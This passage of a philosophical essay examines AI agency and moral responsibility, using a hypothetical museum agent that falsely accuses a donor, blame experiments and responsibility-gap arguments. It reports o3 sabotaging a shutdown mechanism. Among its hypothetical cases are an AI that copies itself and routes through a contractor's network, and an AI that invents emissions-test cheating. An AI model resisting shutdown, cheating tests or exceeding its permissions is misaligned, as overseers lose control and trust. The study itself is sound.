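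The persona is also a less natural candidate for credit when the agent works alone. Keeling and Street's account depends on an exchange between a user and a model, but the museum agent spends much of the night reading its own notes. Chalmers's memory thread fits that work better.

### The argument that these systems have no stable identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents have trouble meeting any definition of agency, because they lack the stable identity that all such definitions take for granted. They set four conditions:

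- Identifiability: an observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
- Continuity: it remains the same agent over time within a run.
- Persistence: it remains the same agent across separate runs, and small disturbances do not radically change it.
- Consistency: its descriptions, aims and actions do not contradict one another.

Perrier and Bennett trace the problem to four features of language models. A model keeps no record between calls, samples its outputs at random, and is sensitive to slight changes in wording. It also receives all its input, including the description of who it is supposed to be, as text, which may be ambiguous or malicious.

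They argue that adding memory does not solve this, because the model receives the memory only as more text and may still contradict it. Memory can also make identity less clear, since two agents may share a store and one agent may switch between stores. Tools leave a log of what happened, but the same instruction may lead to a different tool call next time.

The museum agent's files last from one wake to the next, so the missing records are a problem only for the bare model. The points about randomness and wording are harder to answer, but they concern how reliable the agent is, and people are unreliable too. Perrier and Bennett reply that a human persists no matter how anyone describes them, and that a corporation persists through stable legal practices.

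The comparison with corporations also suggests how an AI agent could have an identity. Other people could recognise MJ Rathbun by its name, accounts and history of contributions, even as its models changed. This identity is fragile, because anyone with its passwords could become MJ Rathbun, but it is enough for people to refer to the same thing from one week to the next.

Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is, both before and after release. For the museum agent, an engineer could restore the same files a hundred times, send an awkward email with slightly different wording each time, and count how often the agent makes the same decision. A low count would be a reason to stop predicting its behaviour from a settled character, although the installation would still have sent every reply.

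### Counting AI agents by their goals

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. Someone lets Claude speed up their slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and one of these systems approves a route through a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the systems no longer exist, and none of the others admits to approving the route.

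Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identification, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from thick identification, which divides AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. They argue that the law needs thick identification to influence AIs directly, because a penalty deters only if it falls on something whose goals it frustrates.

Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and penalise both.

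By this rule, the seventeen copies of Claude might be one agent or seventeen. Arbel and colleagues list six things that make it hard to tell:

- One system can split into a swarm.
- Models from different companies can work as a unit.
- An agent can have all its parts replaced over time.
- Some instances last for moments and others for years.
- A copy may include only the parameters, or the instructions and memories as well.
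- Observers have to infer goals from behaviour, which can mislead them.

Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, as evidence about what some models treat as themselves. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the instruction was to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. This evidence is weak because the sentence about the only copy also made the prompt read like a story about survival, and models are sensitive to wording.

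Counting by goals suits the purpose of deterrence, but it can lead to odd conclusions about who did something. Two burglars who care only about their shared loot may count as one unit for deterrence, even though only one of them broke the window. To avoid the philosophical difficulties, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, in which a digital certificate would show which actions are the company's.

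### Users, designers and artefacts

An alternative is to credit people and machines together. *AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) does this with what it calls triadic agency. A user, meaning whoever commissions the artefact, has a goal and delegates it to a designer. The designer makes an artefact to achieve the goal, and the artefact brings about the result.

Johnson and Verdicchio's example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which American regulators discovered in 2015. Software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched on equipment that reduced emissions. In ordinary driving, the software switched the equipment off, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Managers set the goals for performance and emissions, engineers wrote the software, and the software controlled the engines. They hold that all three were part of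 the agency that produced the fraud. The software had only causal agency, meaning that it affected what happened, while the people also had intentions.

They then imagine that Volkswagen replaces the engineers with an advanced AI. Managers tell it to make the car pass the test without raising the price, and it invents the same trick. The AI is now the designer, but Johnson and Verdicchio still credit it with only causal agency. They trace responsibility to the managers and to the people who built the AI, however many steps back those people are.

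This works well as a method of investigation. For the forgery page, it directs attention to the operator who wrote the instruction, the companies that made the model and the harness, and the installation that published the page. It is less convincing as an account of who acted, because it gives the AI a minor role by assuming that a computation cannot be an intention. Johnson and Verdicchio admit that they have no decisive evidence for this assumption. They also have a practical reason for holding only humans responsible: responsibility exists to make people behave better. That may be a good reason not to blame the AI, but the AI could still have chosen the trick.

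### Acting under supervision

Nyholm developed his account of collaborative agency in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, using self-driving cars and military robots as examples. He describes several grades of agency. A basic agent pursues goals in a way that responds to its surroundings. A principled agent also follows rules, and a supervised agent does so under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and either defend what it did or change it. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car is a supervised agent but not a responsible one.

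Whether a supervised agent acts alone depends on who started the activity and whose goals it serves. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting alone. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and checks that she does it properly, Nyholm says they are raking together, even if she does most of the work. Similarly, a car that drives its passenger to a shop is collaborating with the people who set its goals and supervise it. When an adult and an armed child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible, although the child does most of the robbing.

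As *Instrumental Robots* reconstructs the argument, the important step is from the claim that AI acts under supervision to the claim that it acts together with its supervisors. This seems right for the task as a whole but less so for everything that happens during it. If the parent falls asleep and the child digs up the flower bed, few people would say they dug it up together. Similarly, the operator and the museum agent may be keeping the website up to date together, but that does not make the accusation against the donor a joint act.

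de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raises a related problem. Often many people are involved who are not obviously collaborating with one another. The museum's operator, the staff who trained the model and the donor who sent a false certificate all contributed to the forgery page without sharing any project. MJ Rathbun's operator chose several model providers so that none of them would know the whole of what the agent was doing, which makes it hard to describe the providers as partners in it.

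### The octopus's arm

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that a part can behave very independently without being an agent. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an octopus fetches food, the arm's nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. He argues that the arm still meets Floridi and Sanders's three conditions for agency, because it responds to what it touches, moves without instructions from the brain, and adapts its movements using stored patterns.

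Yet we can describe the movement as fetching only because it brings food to the octopus's mouth. If a severed arm moved in the same way, it might only be twitching. Figà-Talamanca concludes that the arm lacks functional unity, by which he means the ability to both generate and pursue goals. The brain lacks it too, and only the whole animal has it. He says the same of AI systems. The software in a self-driving car calculates routes, but it counts as driving only as part of a journey that a person has chosen.

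He considers the objection that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of running a ship. He answers that an observer can still see that a single sailor is doing something on purpose, which is not true of a compass. By this test, the museum agent is more like the sailor. Someone who read its log without knowing about the operator could tell that it was checking a purchase record to answer a donor. The agent still lacks functional unity because its main goal comes from outside. But then the argument depends on the source of the goal, and the arm's unintelligible movements do little to support it.

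Figà-Talamanca prefers to call AI systems responsive and contested scaffolds. A scaffold is a part of the environment that an agent uses to do something. AI systems are responsive because they adjust their behaviour, and contested because it can be hard to say whose action results. The description suits a person working with a chatbot, but in the case of the forgery page it identifies the difficulty of attributing the action without resolving it.

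### Agency as something people grant

All these accounts look for facts that make something the doer. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) rejects that approach. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, it argues that agency is a status people grant one another in social life, along with the expectation of being held to account, rather than a property an individual has. On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI models have "increasing agency", and researchers should study when people start to treat something as an agent.

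The grammar of some languages gives anthropologists clues about whom speakers regard as a doer. Samoan, for example, can mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell". People also disagree about whether machines are agents. In a 2024 study by Anicker and Flaßhoff, cited by Timaite and Castelle, some participants regarded chatbots as agents after talking to them and others did not.

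They add that companies benefit when the public thinks of products as agents, because blame can then shift from the makers to the products. This warning is useful, but it fits badly with the rest of their view. A company can wrongly shift blame only if there is a fact about who made the decisions, whatever the public believes. If visitors think the museum's curator wrote the forgery page, the logs show that the visitors are wrong.

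The social view is more persuasive about answerability. Whether the donor can demand an apology from the museum agent depends on whether people have a practice of taking its apologies seriously, and nobody could discover such a practice by inspecting the software.

### Experiments on cause and blame

People blamed computers long before AI agents existed. *Who Is to Blame?* cites Batya Friedman's finding that American students held computers responsible when things went wrong. It also cites Alexander Serenko's finding that users held a virtual agent more responsible when it appeared more autonomous.

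*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews later comparisons of humans and machines, which gave mixed results. Malle and colleagues (2015) found that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to make a utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma. Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision. Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed self-driving systems more than the humans involved, but Qiao and colleagues (2025) found little difference in healthcare. According to Joo (2024), people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

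Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with 689 people from Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which someone loses money because an AI hacks bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 for how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the loss. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party.

In the first experiment, 50 participants read that a user asked an AI to make money and that the AI chose to do so by hacking. They rated the AI at 80 for causation and the user at 42. The effect size, which is the average gap between a participant's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, was 0.78. For blame, the ratings were 78 and 45, with an effect size of 0.66. When participants explained their answers, 26% of the explanations mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18%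 a broken norm.

#### Who chose the goal and the method

The second experiment, with 159 recruits, changed what the AI decided. Each participant read one of three versions.

| What the AI chose | Causation: AI | Causation: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack banks | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The method and the goal | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

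The middle version repeated the first experiment with new participants and gave much the same result. The user scored higher on causation in the first version (effect size 0.52), while the AI scored higher in the other two (0.69 and 0.58). Participants gave the higher rating to whichever party had knowingly chosen to hack, even when that was the user and the AI was closer to the loss.

In the third version, the AI decided by itself to seek influence and concluded that it needed money. Its average ratings stayed almost the same, although many philosophers think it matters a great deal whether a system sets its own goal. With groups of about 54 people, the study could have missed a small difference.

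#### The same act by a human and by an AI

The third experiment, with 160 recruits, reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table compares the blame that the AI and the human received when in the same role.

| Role in the story | Blame if an AI | Blame if a human |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack banks | 57 | 87 |
| Hacked banks as told | 47 | 87 |
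| Asked the other only to make money | 26 | 50 |
| Chose to hack banks | 74 | 94 |

The human received more blame in every role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to depart from its instructions. That could explain why an obedient AI received so much less blame than an obedient human, but it explains less well why an AI that chose to hack received less blame than a human who chose to. The two columns come from separate experiments, and participants in the third experiment were on average seven years older than those in the second. The differences of 20 to 40 points are probably too large for the age difference to explain, but the comparison is not randomised.

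The paper also contains some reporting errors. The group sizes for the second experiment add up to 162, three more than the number recruited. The paper gives an effect size of 0.28 for causation for a human who chose to hack, but its test statistic implies about 1.8.

#### Adding the developer and dividing the system

The last two experiments, each with 160 recruits, changed how many parties the story mentioned. In the fourth, the developer either ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks or never ran such tests. In the version where the AI chose the method, participants rated the developer at 82 for causation and the AI at 73, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mentioning the developer left the AI's ratings largely unchanged but significantly lowered the user's, even though the story now said that the user had left the system unsupervised.

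The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the system chose the method, participants rated the tool at 78 for causation, the model at 69 and the user at only 25, about half the user's rating when the story described a single AI. How a report names the parts of a system can therefore affect how much people hold its user to account, even when the user's actions are the same.

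Carro and Lagnado conclude that dividing the AI also lowered its own causation rating, from 80 to 69. But that comparison treats the language model's rating as the whole AI's. The tool's rating of 78 is almost the same as the undivided system's 80, so participants may have credited the part that acted.

All five experiments used written stories about bank hacking that stated exactly who had decided what. They show what people conclude once they know that an AI chose its method, but not whether people can recognise such a choice from the output alone, which is all that a donor reading the forgery page sees.

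### When an attribution is evidence about the system

People's attributions are evidence about a system only if they would have been different had the system been different. Let *A* be the observation that readers see fear in an agent's post, and *H* the hypothesis that the agent is afraid. By Bayes' rule,

odds of *H* after *A* = odds of *H* before × *P*(*A* | *H*) / *P*(*A* | not *H*)

If readers see fear in 80% of posts by frightened agents and 20% of posts by others, then seeing fear in a post multiplies the odds that its agent is frightened by four, so even odds become four to one. If they see fear in 80% of both, seeing it doesn't change the odds.

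The reaction to Moltbook was close to the second case. Bariach (2026), in *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter*, recalls that *The Spectator* asked whether AI had finally developed consciousness, while *Forbes* announced the birth of a machine society. But people could post there too, and Li's timing data could not establish how many of the posts they had prompted. A *Wired* journalist who joined the site disguised as an agent reported that the most successful post was about an agent's anxiety over its mortality. Because the public looked for a human-like ghost in the machine whether agents or disguised people wrote the posts, as Bariach observes, its reaction is not evidence of who wrote them.

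Bariach takes the phrase "the ghost in the machine" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who compared looking for a mind behind behaviour to watching a cricket match and looking for the team spirit as something separate from the play. Bariach thinks people should pay attention to what agents do, since a system can cause harm without any inner life. This is good advice about risk, but it is not enough to establish who did something. On Moltbook, the same words could come from an agent on a timer, an agent whose owner had told it what to write, or a journalist, and readers could not have known which from the words alone.

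Other attributions depend more on the system. Carro and Lagnado's participants changed their ratings when the story changed who had chosen the method, so their judgements responded to a relevant fact. When they rated a human and an AI differently for the same choice, or blamed the user less because the story mentioned more parts, the difference came from their assumptions or from how the story was told. Anicker and Flaßhoff's participants disagreed about whether chatbots were agents, which reflects the participants more than the chatbots unless their conversations were very different.

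Attribution also depends on what observers have seen. A donor who receives one gracious email from the museum agent would probably credit it with tact whether it had weighed her feelings or copied a template. A colleague who has followed the agent's logs for a year and seen it rewrite drafts after learning that a donor was recently bereaved has better evidence, because a template could not easily have produced those changes.

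## Moral agency: whether the system itself can be blamed

Something can act without being open to blame, so people who credit the museum agent with publishing the forgery page need not also blame it. A bear that steals food from campers behaves purposefully and responds to its surroundings, but, as Formosa and colleagues point out, nobody thinks it deserves blame. Toddlers act too, but Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, does not count them as moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

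A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Accounts differ in detail, but they usually require three things beyond agency:

- Grasp of moral reasons: it can recognise that a fact, such as the harm a page would do to someone, counts against an action.
- Control: it can change what it does in the light of such facts.
- Answerability: it can explain, defend or disown what it did when others object.

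Brey (2014) finds similar features in existing definitions, along with the expectation that moral agents will keep to moral standards.

Someone who meets these conditions may still have an excuse on a particular occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most analyses agree that people are responsible only if they helped to cause the outcome, were able to consider the possible consequences, and chose freely. Being misled by a convincing false certificate might excuse the museum agent, as it would excuse a curator. But if the agent cannot grasp why a false accusation matters, it is not open to blame in the first place and so needs no excuse.

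*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) also separates "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents. For example, an eight-year-old who spreads a lie about a classmate may do wrong without deserving the blame an adult would.

### Mindless morality

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) propose a "mind-less morality", which lets them call machines moral agents without first settling whether they have minds, feelings or free will. They judge a system that meets their conditions for agency by a threshold, a limit on features that an observer has chosen to measure. The system is morally good if all its actions stay within the limit and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold allows no unsupported accusations against living people. The museum agent would then be evil if it published 4,000 harmless pages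 and one that called a living donor's painting a forgery without evidence.

Floridi and Sanders can judge animals and organisations in the same way because they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Véliz (2021) rejects this separation in *Moral zombies*. She argues that morality is about evaluation, so if we can identify something as a moral agent, we must also be able to evaluate it as responsible.

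Comparing a system's actions with a threshold may be an evaluation, as Floridi and Sanders could answer, but it does not show that the system deserves blame. A food inspector also compares milk with a limit on bacteria, and milk that exceeds the limit is not to blame. Accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense helps an investigator find the system that needs correcting, and they don't claim that it also establishes blame.

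*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects to their view on other grounds, using an imagined artificial agent controlled by a table of rules. If the table cannot change, a designer who inspects it can see that the agent differs from a human being in a way a user might miss. The paper concludes that an agent like this is not a moral agent. The museum agent is a mixed case, because its parameters are fixed but its notes can change. However, the ability to change its own rules can't be enough to make a system blameworthy, since a learning thermostat also revises its schedule.

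### Keshet's argument

Keshet argues that language models cannot be morally responsible, even though people can judge their outputs as right or wrong. His argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which actions express commitments that the agent can answer for.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
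3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to own their actions, so they lack this free will.
5. Therefore language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Someone who deliberately deceives another person expresses a commitment, however bad, and is open to blame for it, unlike someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. In another of Keshet's examples, a person who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed to, can recognise whether she has succeeded, and can acknowledge or disown the commitment. He thinks this requires intrinsic intentionality because the commitment must mean something to her, not only to people observing her.

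Negligence is a problem for Keshet's first premise. A curator who forgets to check the catalogue may deserve blame, even though forgetting expresses no commitment to carelessness. Keshet could reply that the curator is still the kind of being that makes commitments and can answer for her lapses. The premise is more plausible as a claim about what a responsible being must be capable of than about what every blameworthy action must express.

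### Sampling and revision

Much of Keshet's case for the fourth step concerns the random draw that selects each token. He argues that variation between runs is not choice, because randomness does not make anyone the author of the result.

He is right about randomness, but the random draw may explain very little of a system's behavior. Suppose the museum agent clears the painting in 96% of runs and accuses the donor in 4% when the catalogue contains a purchase record, and these percentages reverse when an engineer removes the record. The presence or absence of the record then explains the general pattern, and the draw explains only the exceptions. If the program always took the most likely token, there would be no random draw, but it would still be unclear whether the model had chosen anything. Sampling is therefore equally poor evidence for and against choice.

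Keshet also points out that models learn to predict human text from the words that precede it in the original, not from their own earlier outputs. In his view, they therefore learn without generating text or correcting themselves. This describes only the first stage of training for many current models. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its own attempts. This can teach a model to correct mistakes, though a higher score is not a moral reason to correct them.

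Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem closer to deliberating. Keshet replies that these steps come from the same statistical process. A model may write several explanations and select the most frequent or consistent one without understanding them as competing reasons.

That fairly describes a program that counts votes among its answers, but not every kind of revision. Suppose the museum agent drafts the accusation, searches the archive, finds a purchase record from 1962 and deletes the sentence because of what the record contains, not because most of its drafts agree. Keshet can say that learned patterns produced the deletion, but a curator's training also produces her corrections. To distinguish the two cases, he has to say that the record meant something to the curator but not to the museum agent.

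On ownership, Keshet says that a model's computations involve no self-reference. Yet the museum agent could read its log, write that it published a false page on Tuesday, and correct the page because of that entry. This self-reference affects what the agent does, but Keshet could still deny that the agent regards the mistake as its own. So here too, his argument depends much more on intrinsic intentionality than on sampling.

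### Functionalism and the intentional stance

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything with the right organisation can have one. Keshet answers that a system could match a person's outputs without its states meaning anything to it. Most functionalists could agree, because they also require the right organisation between input and output, which Block's lookup table lacks even though its outputs are right.

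Keshet adds that even the right organisation would not be enough without intrinsic meaning. That claim contradicts functionalism but gives no independent reason to reject it. Functionalists still have to show that language models have the organisation that moral responsibility requires.

Keshet objects to the intentional stance on the grounds that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help people predict its behavior without showing that it has any. List can reply that a successful explanation is evidence of beliefs rather than a definition of them. Physicists believe in gravity partly because it explains how objects move. Similarly, if treating the museum agent as having beliefs explains its conduct better than any alternative, that is some evidence that it has them.

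### List on free will

Keshet agrees with compatibilists that free will does not require indeterminism, so he thinks his argument is consistent with their view. But he denies that language models meet even the compatibilist's conditions, because he thinks they do not recognise reasons as reasons. List's three conditions (intentional agency, alternatives and causal control) are a more detailed test.

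A system needs beliefs and goals to have intentional agency. Critics object that language models lack beliefs because they give different users inconsistent answers. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, so training might produce them as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably represented places and dates even when the wording of the prompt changed. These findings are better evidence of beliefs than of goals.

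People can meet List's condition about alternatives even when their minds are made up. Martin Luther reportedly told his accusers that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have recanted but was not prepared to abandon his values. A model's trained refusal to reveal a donor's address might resemble Luther's stand, or it might be more like a compulsion. If the model would reveal the address to a paramedic in an emergency, the refusal looks less like a compulsion, because it depends on the reasons for and against refusing.

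An agent has causal control if its mental states make the difference to what it does. List's example is raising his arm to vote. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote "yes", and with that intention he would also have raised it in other similar circumstances. For the forgery page, an engineer could check whether the accusation disappears when the museum agent no longer believes the painting is doubtful, and whether it remains when the morning's emails arrive in a different order. If both are true, the belief controls the accusation in List's sense.

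Even a system that met all three conditions might not be blameworthy. List thinks animals may have free will but lack the moral cognition that responsibility requires. The museum agent could therefore choose freely and be no more blameworthy than the bear.

### Whether a moral agent must feel

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity, protect vulnerable people, and insult and betray others without feeling anything. She argues that they cannot be moral agents, and that today's algorithms resemble them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

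1. To act for a moral reason, a being must care about it.
2. A being that feels nothing cannot care about anything.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. Therefore algorithms cannot act for moral reasons, and so cannot be morally responsible.

Suppose a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. According to Véliz, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which has no idea what aching arms feel like and is only following an instruction. People imagine the pain or pleasure an action would cause, and this moves them to act or hold back. They don't need to have felt every kind of pain, but they need some sense of what pain and pleasure are like.

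Some of Véliz's evidence fits older programs better than language models. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that it cannot object to its task. But current models often change an answer after reading an argument, and GPT-4 refused to translate instructions for an explosive once a user named the explosive. These responses show that a program's behaviour can depend on a moral consideration, but they don't refute Véliz's claim that the program doesn't care about it.

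She also warns that instructions are only a substitute for moral reasons. A program that avoids making people cry will usually avoid hurting them, but it will also wrongly avoid vaccinating a child. A language model can handle this exception because it does not work from a single fixed rule. But a training score is also a substitute for moral reasons, and a model might learn to sound considerate because considerate replies score well.

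Semler disputes the second premise, arguing that desires do not have to involve feelings. Someone may want a marker to write on a whiteboard without there being anything it is like to want it. A being without consciousness could likewise want other people to be well off, and this desire could move it to help them.

Semler also denies that understanding harm requires having felt it. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Someone who has been sad may still not understand depression, so similar experience does not guarantee understanding. She then imagines a zombie that injures someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no clear reason why its lack of feeling should prevent people from holding it responsible.

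These examples weaken Véliz's argument but do not refute it. The example of the person who was sad shows that experience may not be enough for moral understanding, but it could still be necessary. The people who understand the octopus's suffering have all felt pain of some kind. Semler acknowledges this limit and calls her claim partly speculative, since nothing is known to have moral understanding without consciousness. She also accepts that her argument will not persuade people whose theories of responsibility center on emotions.

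Semler and Véliz both conclude that existing AI systems are not moral agents, but for different reasons. In her thesis, completed in January 2025, Semler argues that they lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence. Models have become much more capable since then, so researchers would need to test current systems again. Véliz argues that more capable systems would still not be moral agents unless they could also feel.

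### Testing for moral competence

Semler's account suggests that such a test should look for moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding, which she requires in addition to intentional action. She thinks having moral concepts involves at least being able to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. To test this, the operator could tell the museum agent that it may now use blue headings, against the house style, and may also publish accusations without evidence. If the agent treats both permissions alike, it may be treating morality as one more set of instructions. If it adopts the headings but still objects to the accusations, it has passed one small part of the test.

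To be responsive, a moral agent must notice morally relevant facts, treat them as reasons for or against an action, and change its decision accordingly. Semler's example is a man choosing between a quick route home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would injure nobody. He might notice the bystander without counting the injury as a reason to take the slower route. An engineer could test for this by giving the museum agent the same weak evidence about a living donor's painting and about one whose owner died in 1700. An agent that responds to the risk of harm should be more cautious about the living donor, even when the donor's name or the wording of the email changes.

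Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, including explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but different case. A model may have memorised an explanation from its training text, so its answers to new cases are better evidence of understanding. Formosa and colleagues likewise think that a non-conscious system might count as a limited moral agent only if it could deliberate in varied new situations. They contrast this with a toaster whose warning light comes on when it is too hot to touch. The toaster does not deliberate about people's safety, even though its designers had that in mind.

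Keshet doubts that good answers in such a test would show moral judgement. A model may state in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking one in another, yet be unable to reconcile the two. An engineer could test this by showing both statements to a system that has a memory. If the system gives one up, or explains why the cases differ, and then acts on that position for weeks, it has behaved as though the position binds it. This would answer Keshet's point about inconsistency, but not his demand for intrinsic meaning.

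Explanations are a weaker test of answerability, because models can make up reasons afterwards, as Shkolnikov's did. People do this too, but a human curator usually remembers some of what she was thinking.

### What blame or punishment could achieve

Punishment usually aims to give wrongdoers what they deserve, deter them and others, reform them, or stop them from doing more harm. Véliz argues that locking a robot in a cell "would be mere staging", because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom. Similarly, deleting a program that has no interest in continuing would not punish it.

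Formosa and colleagues suggest that a non-conscious system could be a limited moral agent without being a moral patient (a being to whom others can owe duties). Semler similarly thinks such a system could deserve praise even though praise could not make it happy. If they are right, the museum agent might one day deserve blame even though nothing anyone did to it, including punishment, could make it suffer.

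Deterrence does not require suffering, but it does require the system to expect the penalty and change its plans to avoid it. This is harder to achieve when the system can be copied or restored. If a hundred museums run the same model with different memory files, shutting down one installation won't change the others' plans unless somebody tells them about it or retrains the model. If the operator restores a backup from before the penalty, the museum agent will have no record of the penalty and may publish the same page again.

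A backup also changes how much is lost when a system is deleted. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, considers AI persons who can be restored from stored copies, and asks what difference it makes if a copy is ten years old. Deleting the museum agent would erase a day's notes if there were a copy from the previous night, and a year's notes if there were no copy. In either case the model would remain, and other programs could go on using it.

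Copying and editing also make it unclear whom to blame. If the operator duplicates the museum agent after it publishes the page, both copies' logs record the publication. It seems arbitrary to blame only one copy, but blaming both would produce two culprits for one act. If the operator then deletes the entry from one log, that copy can no longer account for the page from its own records. A person who forgets her crime still committed it, but she has one continuous body and life connecting her to it, whereas the two copies have equal claims to continue the original.

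Editing the system is often the most effective response. The operator can remove the rule that treats gifts without purchase records as doubtful, and can block the museum agent from publishing accusations. This protects donors without requiring anyone to decide whether the agent deserves blame. An owner would also fix a faulty thermostat, so the success of editing isn't evidence that the system is a moral agent.

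Criticism could achieve something different if the system understood it. Suppose the donor writes that the page has damaged her reputation, and the museum agent apologises and records the lesson. If it then avoids only the word "forgery", her complaint has worked like an edit to its rules. If it also declines to repeat a rumour that a rival gallery bought stolen goods, it has applied her reason to a case she never mentioned. Semler could count that as a sign of moral understanding, but Véliz would still ask whether the agent felt anything when it read her letter.

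## Human responsibility for what was started and left running

The museum agent's operator may be open to blame for the forgery page, even if the agent is not, because the operator let it publish without approval. But the operator had never heard of the painting, and people do not usually blame someone for something they neither knew about nor could have prevented.

### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame include a control condition and a knowledge condition. Someone meets the control condition if they could have prevented the harm by acting differently. They meet the knowledge condition if they knew, or should have known, that what they were doing might cause it. For example, a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail lacks control, and a cook who serves food that a supplier has secretly contaminated lacks knowledge.

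Matthias (2004) holds in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts. He explains that the operating manual for an ordinary machine divides responsibility between manufacturer and operator. It describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the unwritten instructions for candles do not cover explosions.

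### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. In one of his examples, a lift system in an office tower adjusts itself to traffic to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a small child.

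His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fairness: it is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. Learning: some machines change their own rules while they operate, so their makers and operators cannot predict or control everything they do.
3. Supervision: people often cannot watch these machines and correct them in time, because the machines work too fast or have better information, or because supervision would cost too much.
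4. Therefore these machines do some harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot explore planets or control traffic. The learning premise also applies to the museum agent, which wrote the rule about purchase records that led to the accusation.

The conclusion does not quite establish a responsibility gap, which also requires that blame seem appropriate. Matthias himself describes a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when signals from Earth take 20 minutes to arrive. He says that nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. The stranded executive may likewise have had bad luck for which nobody is responsible.

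In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow uses a case that is much harder to dismiss as bad luck. An autonomous weapon deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone is responsible for deaths like these.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the risk, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
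3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the officer's orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

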